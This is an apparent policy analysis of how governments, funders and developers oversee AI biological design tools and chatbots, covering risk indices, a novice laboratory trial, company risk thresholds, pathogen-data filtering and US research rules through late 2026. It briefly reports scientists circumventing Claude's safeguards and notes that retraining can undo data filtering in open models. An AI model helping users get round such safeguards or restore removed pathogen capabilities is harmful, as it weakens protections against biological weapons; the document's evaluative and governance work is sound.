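The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for specific developments and assess the risk when one occurred. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, evaluators would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess whether it could help make a weapon. The bacterial viruses come close to meeting that condition, depending on how often a model must succeed for its results to count as predictable.

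The National Academies committee considered new data the earliest sign of a new AI capability. This supports the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to sort pathogen data into levels and counts against rules based mainly on computing power. Epoch AI also found that a lack of good data seems to limit biological models more than a lack of computing power does. The largest biological models with available estimates used about 10²⁴ operations in training, far below the example threshold in *AI and biosecurity*.

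### Rating individual tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated specific tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria, the team defined eight categories of tools, such as protein engineering and pathogen property prediction, and found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts. It narrowed these to 367 that might have leading capabilities, then to 57 that represented a range of tasks and designs. For each of the 57, the team considered how the tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

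RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they need case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools can perform tasks such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5 percent of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, are fully open source.

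The team deliberately chose advanced tools to rate, so the quarter it rated Red does not represent biological AI tools as a whole. The 13 Red tools are about 1 percent of all the tools it found, though it rated only the ones it chose. This supports the argument, made by both NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center, that strict rules should apply to very few tools. The ratings are only a first step. Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools, which could show that some are more or less capable than they seem.

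Chan and colleagues, who put the index's total at 1,107 tools, report no correlation in it between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were not keeping the riskier tools more tightly controlled. NTI's framework relies on developers to do that, but it came out after the index. The finding is therefore evidence of how much developers' practices would have to change under the framework, not that the framework has failed.

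The 57 tools came from 24 countries. A US law requiring tests before release would therefore leave some of the most advanced tools untested, unless foreign developers had American partners or other governments passed similar laws.

Any fixed list of risky tools also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they emerge, and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. Under NTI's framework, two careful developers might rate the same tool differently. The calculator could help with this, but its estimates will still depend on developers answering honestly.

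### Beginners in a laboratory

The National Academies study and the index barely address whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

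The participants attempted five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a virus used in gene therapy. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so the participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

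AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also progressed further through nearly every stage of the other tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

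The chatbots often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show more clearly than text how to handle cells.

#### How much the trial can show

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The results therefore suggest that a very large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could have missed one big enough to worry about.

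The models are also old, and developers have released several generations since the trial. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off, so they do not explain the weak result.

Other conditions of the trial could have pushed the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But they also could not study outside the sessions, which a determined attacker could do.

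Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial makes this less plausible for complete beginners using mid-2025 models. It provides much less evidence about people with some training, who can ask better questions and recognize a bad answer.

AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If physical skill is the main obstacle, Alexanian's proposal to screen users of automated laboratories becomes more important, because robots could do the work that the beginners found hardest. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot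 followed to assemble DNA.

Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would be very useful, especially with more participants, including some with basic laboratory training. If people with AI finished the core tasks far more often, the case for compulsory testing of general-purpose models would be much stronger. If they still did no better, screening DNA orders and automated laboratories would probably be a better use of limited money.

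### Assessments of newer models

AI companies' own assessments have become more worrying since the trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

In mid-2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

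These judgments do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, since the models are newer and the lower threshold concerns people with some technical background. But they are a company's interpretation of its own tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Slow tests are a problem when a company releases a new model every few months.

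Such tests may also be a poor measure of real danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of* concluded that company tests of an earlier generation of models were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests provided little evidence either way. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in adding precautions. The gap between tests and real danger was still a concern in September 2026, when it was the main subject of Turner's review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

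These doubts strengthen the case for independent evaluators, which *AI and biosecurity* proposed that a federal agency oversee. They also weaken its case for letting the agency restrict a model because of a bad result, since a company could reasonably dispute what the result meant. More laboratory experiments with human participants would help resolve these doubts, but they are expensive and take months.

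Government assessments in late 2026 were mixed. In October, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found models getting better at answering biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid from start to finish. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. In November, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may not present any risk.

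#### Scientists who got around the safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked the scientists, according to CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service adds that they had circumvented safeguards, including some meant to prevent access from certain parts of the world. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

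A working scientist would pass many of the identity checks in the managed-access proposals. The cases therefore support the other half of those proposals, which has developers monitor users after approving them. Anthropic could do this because it runs Claude on its own computers.

#### Chatbots that run biological tools

Many of the 2023 and 2024 proposals treated language models and biological tools separately. This separation is becoming harder to justify because language models can now act as agents that run other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents can already operate biological tools, which may reduce the expertise users need.

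An evaluator who tests a protein model and a chatbot separately could miss what they can do together. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center asked for tests of how much a chatbot helps someone use a biological tool, and that request now looks more urgent.

### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI examined 1,196 biology-related models released after September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of them. Of the most advanced language models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the rest. An earlier survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards for 3 percent. The surveys may have counted safeguards differently, but there is no sign of much improvement.

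These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Most biological tools pose little risk and need no safeguards. Epoch AI also relied mainly on AI to extract information from published papers. Its staff checked every safeguard it reported, but Epoch AI could have missed safeguards that developers never wrote about. The share of high-risk tools with effective safeguards would be a much better measure, and researchers could calculate it by checking each of the index's 13 Red tools.

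Even so, the survey is strong evidence against relying on developers to act voluntarily. Despite the voluntary pledge to evaluate biological models before release, only 2.3 percent of the surveyed models had a reported test for dangerous capabilities. Many of their developers had probably never signed the pledge, which is a limitation of any pledge. Crook's checklists would have the same problem unless funders required them. The survey strengthens the case for requiring such tests by law, or at least as a condition of grants, but only for the riskiest models.

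Developers seldom limit access either. Only 3.8 percent of the models were available solely through an API, an arrangement that would face lighter checks under NTI's framework. Access to the newest commercial tools may be more restricted. Teran, writing for NTI in 2026, describes advanced capabilities becoming concentrated in managed-access programs for businesses, while companies keep more of their biological data to themselves. This could keep powerful tools away from attackers without new rules, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the tools can do.

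A safeguard may also change after evaluators test it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that general-purpose models' scores on a test of their safeguards changed from one day to the next. SecureBio took this as evidence that companies were adjusting the safeguards. A single test before release, which several of the proposals would require, could therefore be out of date within weeks. Regular testing would help only with models that a company hosts.

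### Leaving pathogen data out of training

Users can remove filtering software from an open model, so some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of its training, as was done for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

Leaving viral data out of a model's training weakens its predictions about viruses. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training could restore some of the missing ability in an openly released model. Black and colleagues had no version of the model trained on the full data to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the loss they had reversed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They found that leaving out viral data worked, especially in larger models, but that the effect did not last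 once others could retrain the model.

Removing virus data is still worthwhile for a model that stays on its developer's computers, since users cannot retrain it without permission. Undoing the removal also takes some effort, which may stop people who are careless or unskilled. But it is a poor reason for a university committee or funder to treat an open model as permanently safe, because other people can reverse it.

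The evidence therefore favors NTI's preference for keeping the riskiest models behind an API. It also somewhat supports controls on data, because retraining a model requires suitable data. But the Biosecurity Data Levels would not restrict published data, so they could limit abilities that depend on new laboratory measurements but not those that a model can learn from public sequences.

Nobody knows how many dangerous abilities depend on the laboratory measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of how adding or removing particular datasets changes what a model can do. If measurements are essential, governments could get a lot of protection by guarding a few datasets. If sequences are enough, the data levels would lose much of their value, and access to the models would matter more. Crook and Maiwald worked on both the data-levels proposal and the 2026 study of data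 removal, so it would help if groups with no stake in data controls ran some of these tests.

*We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (2026) calls more broadly for basic measurements of what biological models can do, how quickly those abilities are changing, and which interventions would still matter as the models improve.

A safeguard that survived retraining would change the argument over open release more than any of these measurements. Maiwald and colleagues mention a method, tried on language models, that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model so developers can remove it before release. If this worked for biological tools and were hard to reverse, the university group with the vaccine model could publish a version without the sensitive knowledge and share the complete version only with researchers it had vetted.

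## What federal research policy did with computational biology

A university group that published only a safer version of its vaccine model would be doing so voluntarily. Federal research policy could require a review, but the 2014 dual-use rules did not cover *in silico* (computational) experiments.

The government has since rewritten the policy twice. The 2024 version encouraged institutions to review certain computational models. The 2026 version drops this encouragement but seems to require universities to check nearly every biological model they build against a definition written for laboratory work.

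### Voluntary review in the 2024 policy

The U.S. Government policy of May 2024 addressed computational research in a section on work outside its scope. Section 6.2.2 encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that might produce models "directly enabling the design" of a novel biological agent or toxin, or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (one that scientists have altered in ways that could let it start a pandemic). The institution would weigh the model's benefits and risks and decide whether the research should proceed. If it did, the institution might also write a plan for sharing the results and any related datasets. The advice applied regardless of who funded the research.

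Laboratory projects in the policy's two main categories went through similar steps, but the funding agency had to approve their plans and could withdraw money if scientists ignored them. Plans for models needed no such approval. A university did not have to report what it found when it reviewed a protein model, and it faced no penalty for skipping the review. A committee unsure about a model could ask the funding agency for advice.

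The definition the White House considered in 2023 also covered datasets good enough to build such a model, while section 6.2.2 mentions datasets only as something to share responsibly. The final rules as a whole were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

This was a reasonable compromise, since universities had objected to mandatory review and Inglesby and colleagues had called it premature. It gave universities willing to do the review a definition they could use and let the others wait. But the word "directly" probably excludes a general protein or genome model that becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it on viral data, as scientists have since done with Evo 2.

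It is unclear how many universities followed the advice. The survey by Gillum and colleagues ended in April 2024, just before the policy came out, so it does not cover their response. The Van Andel Institute requires permission for some computer studies of listed pathogens. Most universities probably had little capacity for optional reviews because mandatory ones were increasing. COGR wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and puts substantial new burdens on committees and administrators.

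### The executive order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which led to the policy's replacement. The order focused on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

Within two days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded its arrangements for carrying out the 2024 policy, and it stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), followed in June and covered projects already under way. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such projects if foreign entities ran them in countries of concern or in places without adequate oversight,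 and would suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place.

Computational models had little to do with these events, but the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, stopped backing the advice about them almost as soon as it took effect. Universities could still follow the advice voluntarily.

The order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy by September 2025, when Reason (2025) interviewed Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor. Nickels called the lack of a new policy "very disappointing". The White House issued one ten months later.

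### The review process in the July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20 and came out on July 28. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity, or re-creating an extinct one. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that is intended to achieve one of these outcomes, does achieve one, or has a substantial risk of doing so.

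A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of these outcomes. Agencies may fund it after extra review.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had criticized such lists a year earlier.

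Suppose a virologist wants to learn how an avian influenza virus changes as it grows in cow cells. The aim is to understand outbreaks on farms, but the virus might become better adapted to mammals. The process would go like this:

1. Before applying for a grant, the virologist decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. Because it might, the virologist and the university's institutional review entity make a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful.
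3. The funding agency checks the attestation. It can also flag projects that scientists and their universities have missed.
4. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the virologist and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. These go to a single review body for the whole federal government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.
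5. The agency makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university committee reviews the plan at least once a year. The virologist must stop work immediately and report within 24 hours if the research may have crossed into the banned category.

The 2014 rules let scientists carry out DURC once they had a plan for doing it safely. Under the new policy, the plan must show how they will change their experiments to avoid the banned research.

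Most scientists will attest that their project raises no concerns. To discourage false answers, the federal review body may audit up to 25 percent of these attestations each year. The penalties are much the same as in the DNA screening policy, including loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The July policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, so a knowingly false attestation could lead to a lawsuit for damages. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result, even by honest mistake, can face the same loss of funding.

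University committees therefore keep much of their work, with a federal body above them. Under the 2024 policy, a panel in the relevant department already reviewed the riskiest projects, and one body will now replace those panels. Helena had asked for independent review in 2023, and the Institute for Progress had proposed federal audits of universities' decisions. The new system resembles both ideas, although the White House credits neither. The agencies that fund the research will set up the new body, so it is less independent than its official name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests.

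Neither level of review has to include anyone who understands AI. A university committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The federal body's required fields range from molecular biology to law enforcement and include cybersecurity, but not machine learning or computational biology. The body can add other fields.

### What the policy does about AI

The policy covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous biological agent even when the design came from a computer, so a laboratory cannot avoid review by arguing that a model generated the mutations.

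The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when scientists use it to design novel biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". This exception covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern.

This exception does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A US university could use federal money to train a model that designs more transmissible viruses, provided nobody built them, but could not use it for a harmless study of plant proteins if a partner abroad was on the government's list. The exception may sensibly protect American research from rivals, but it does little to stop someone from misusing a dangerous model.

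The White House will also convene a group of federal agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, including in silico research. The high-risk life sciences policy sets no deadline for creating the group, gives it no authority over any project and does not require it to publish anything. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's power by describing it as a new oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop the technology. The group's findings could still influence the next version of the policy, which the White House must review at least every four years.

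There is a good case for leaving computational work unregulated, because if the government bans an experiment, a computer study may give scientists a safer way to approach the same question. But the ban also gives virologists a new reason to move their work onto computers, where nobody has to consider the consequences of publishing the model.

### Whether universities must still assess models

A project that the ban does not cover may still need an assessment. The U.S. Government requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to evaluate "all proposed or ongoing life sciences research" against the policy's definitions, including research the government does not fund. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page repeats that definition for its own scientists.

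Others read the requirement just as broadly. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes new review and reporting requirements for "all life sciences research". The law firm Butler Snow, in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, advises institutions to expect to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing work.

A university probably has to check a protein model against the two definitions of gain-of-function research, but the model will almost never meet them. Both kinds of research involve work "with a biological agent", which means a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one, and a viral sequence in a computer file is none of these.

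The policy's references to information risks probably do not extend it to research without a biological agent, although they could be read that way. The harms to society that the policy covers can include an "information hazard", and scientists must consider "informational" risks when they assess a project. A published model that designs pandemic viruses would be an obvious example. But both phrases describe the harm that research with a biological agent might cause.

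The policy requires extra review for *potential* gain-of-function research but does not prohibit it. So although the policy does not prohibit computational research either, that research is not clearly exempt from the review. The White House most likely meant to exempt it, because the sentence about computational work contrasts with the one explaining when the policy applies. CITI Program, which trains research staff, also reads the policy this way, saying that the requirements apply when scientists plan to create or modify a covered agent, or when an entity of concern is involved.

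If that reading is right, a university has to check every model and record that it does not meet the definitions, but nobody has to find out what the model can do. Section 6.2.2 at least directed universities to the right question, whether a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The new assessment is mandatory, but it mostly establishes whether the research involves handling a virus.

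CITI Program also found that the policy is inconsistent about who needs a committee. One section requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-sciences funding. Under the second rule, a college with a bioinformatics department and no pathogen laboratory might have to appoint five experts to a committee with nothing to review.

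NIH is making the same distinction between computational and laboratory research in its biosafety rules. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would extend those rules from genetically engineered material to a much wider range of biohazards. It also wants to strengthen universities' biosafety committees, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). But NIH's summary of the changes (2026) limits the draft to research "in laboratory settings", so the committees could gain more responsibility for pathogens without gaining any for models.

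### Two projects under both policies

Suppose a university group with federal funding trains a model on avian influenza sequences. It uses the model to design versions of a surface protein that existing antibodies would not recognize, and plans to publish the model. The work helps vaccine designers prepare for future strains. In a second project, the group wants to build the most promising designs into live viruses and test whether a vaccine still works against them.

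| | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model only:** must anyone assess it? | No, but the university should consider doing so | Probably, though the model is very unlikely to meet the definitions |
| **Model only:** can federal money pay for it? | Yes | Yes, unless an entity of concern is involved |
| **Model only:** who decides how to release it? | The group, perhaps with advice from a university committee | The group |
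| **Live viruses:** who reviews the project? | The university committee and the funding agency, plus a department-level panel for the highest-risk work | The university committee, the single federal body and the funding agency, unless the ban applies |
| **Live viruses:** can federal money pay for it? | Yes, if the benefits justify the risks and the agency approves a plan | Very likely not in this form |

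The second project would very likely fall under the 2026 ban because its goal is a virus that can escape a vaccine. The group could argue that the work will help produce better vaccines, since reviewers are supposed to weigh such benefits against the possible harm to society. A safer option would be to put the designed proteins on particles that cannot reproduce. The new mitigation plans are meant to include changes like this, although reviewers might still disagree about whether it was enough.

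The outcome for the first project is almost the same under both policies. The group can publish the model either way. The main difference is that in 2026 it no longer has an official reason to ask a committee for advice first.

The outcome is worse if different people carry out the two projects. Once the university group has published its model, a company with no federal funding could download it and build the viruses without being bound by either policy. The 2026 version "strongly" encourages such companies to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later, but that warning has no force for a company that does not want federal funding. The White House acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law, and an interagency group will consider how to deal with private work. For now, the company's DNA supplier might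 be the only outsider able to notice, but the November 2026 screening policy does not require suppliers to screen private customers.

### Reactions

Critics of the 2026 policy mostly discussed laboratory research, and many thought the policy's definitions were too vague. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the government intended it to discourage infectious disease research in general.

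Lipsitch and Gronvall had both viewed the 2024 policy more favorably. Lipsitch gave it an A minus for being clearer than the older guidance, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*, and Gronvall said its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it. The 2025 executive order drew complaints about vague wording, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and the White House then had more than a year to write something clearer.

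The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the policy's broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The new committee would probably make oversight of laboratory work more consistent between universities and between agencies, but it does not fill the much larger gap in oversight of AI models.

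The administration sees the policy very differently. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it a "paradigm shift" and stressed that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication. Even if that is true, a scientist who could lose five years of funding over a misjudgment has a strong reason to avoid any work close to what the policy restricts.

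### The autumn deadlines

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the single review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to universities. Officials also had until November 17 for the lists of entities of concern.

NIH appears to have missed the November date. Later that month, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future regulatory changes on its *Immediate* page and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. According to the same page, NIH issued guidance on DNA screening on November 13, eight days after that policy came out, so the agency can work quickly. It is harder to tell whether agencies met the October deadline, because they could have appointed the review body without announcing it.

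Agencies may also have an excuse in another passage of the policy, which gives departments 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue guidance. Universities have to set up their committees and training by the same date, so some could receive the guidance on the day of their own deadline.

Any delay hurts laboratory scientists most. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay on hold until both the guidance and the review system exist. A virologist whose work stopped that summer may have been waiting well over a year to learn whether it was dangerous.

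Computational groups can continue their work, but their universities have to write procedures without knowing how to handle models. The guidance could settle this by stating in a sentence or two whether a purely computational project needs an assessment. If such projects do need one, the form would be an easy place to restore the question from section 6.2.2.

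## What governments and companies did with model testing and managed access

Federal research policy never required anyone to find out what a biological AI model can do, though federal AI policy came closer to doing so for just under 15 months.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (October 2023) used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some power over private industry for national defense. It directed the Department of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until NIST published guidance on those tests, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use.

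The order clearly required companies to report test results, but it was much less clear whether they had to run tests. A company that had never looked for biological risks could truthfully report that it had found none, just as a research group could under Crook's checklists. The order also gave officials no power to stop a release.

The order's reporting thresholds, 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for biological models, were temporary, and Commerce could change them. The lower threshold made sense because biological tools need much less computing power. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), published the following month, warned that rules written for language models may work less well for biological tools, both because of this difference and because developers often release these tools openly. The lower threshold addressed the difference in computing power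 but not open release, since a developer could file a report and then post the weights online.

The rule might also have missed many of the developers it was meant to cover. It applied to "companies", which may not include university groups. The order formally defined a covered model as one trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers), and few biological tools are that large.

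The genome model Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, is an exception. Training it took about 2.25×10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the biological threshold. Its developers released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order on January 20.

The order also asked agencies to study the problem. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could pose a biological threat. The Department of Homeland Security had to advise the president on regulating risky models. The Department of Defense had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, which became *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* adds that the order's security reviews of federal data also dealt with biological weapons.

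### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute asked the public how to make chemical and biological models safer. Its request, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), covers protein design tools, genome assembly tools and automated laboratories, among others. The institute asked whether one test could work for several types of model, and which datasets could make a model more dangerous if used to train it further after release. It also asked what might happen if a language model ran a specialized biological tool, or if several models ran a laboratory without human help.

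These were the right questions, but replies were due December 3, seven weeks before the change of administration. In its reply, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for tests, a way to check that safeguards work, and policies on who should receive the weights of a worrying model.

The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, but with a different purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). A few days earlier, he had said that people wanted a place to learn whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The new center kept biosecurity on its list of risks to evaluate.

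#### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, put CAISI in charge of working with developers to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, including biological weapons. CAISI would also build and update tests with national security agencies and research institutions.

These instructions were for agencies, so they required nothing of developers. The only new requirement in the plan's biosecurity section was that institutions with federal research funding would have to buy DNA from companies that screened orders. Another part of the plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models, whereas managed access would restrict such releases for the riskiest biological tools. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the section on evaluations but noted that the plan's value would depend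 on later orders and on what agencies did.

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised CAISI to include biological models in its testing, but only very few of them. Hopkins wanted CAISI to choose models by their training data, range of uses and how well they work with other models, as well as by size, and then offer to help the developers with testing. Hopkins also warned against copying AI companies' long series of expensive biological tests, and wanted CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-level risks.

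This is good advice for a small agency, although, like the Center's earlier priority tests, it would leave out toxins.

#### What CAISI has done

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI also hired SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, to develop tests for biological threats. The European Commission's AI Office later chose a group that includes SecureBio for similar work under the EU's AI Act (SecureBio, 2026).

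The government is therefore doing some of the testing the Johns Hopkins Center had asked for, but outsiders can see little of it. The first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

All five companies build large general-purpose models. CAISI's official task is to help test commercial systems, a category that excludes most university tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges CAISI to also evaluate biological design tools, including noncommercial ones.

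CAISI has since changed its name again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses the new name and still describes the center's agreements with developers as voluntary.

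#### A review for hacking, not biology

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials decide which models to include by measuring how well each can carry out or prevent cyberattacks, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

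The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials may therefore be willing to intervene when a model alarms them enough, but developers of biological tools cannot tell from that case what would prompt an intervention.

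### How much is still voluntary

According to the Congressional Research Service, as of mid-November 2026 Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad power to regulate AI, in biology or elsewhere. A US developer can release a biological model without a federal test. Companies that invite outside testers often decide what the testers may examine, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* points out that nothing obliges the companies to act on the findings.

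Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a larger role. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework from Anthropic under which developers of the most advanced models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government should decide in advance which warning signs will make it act.

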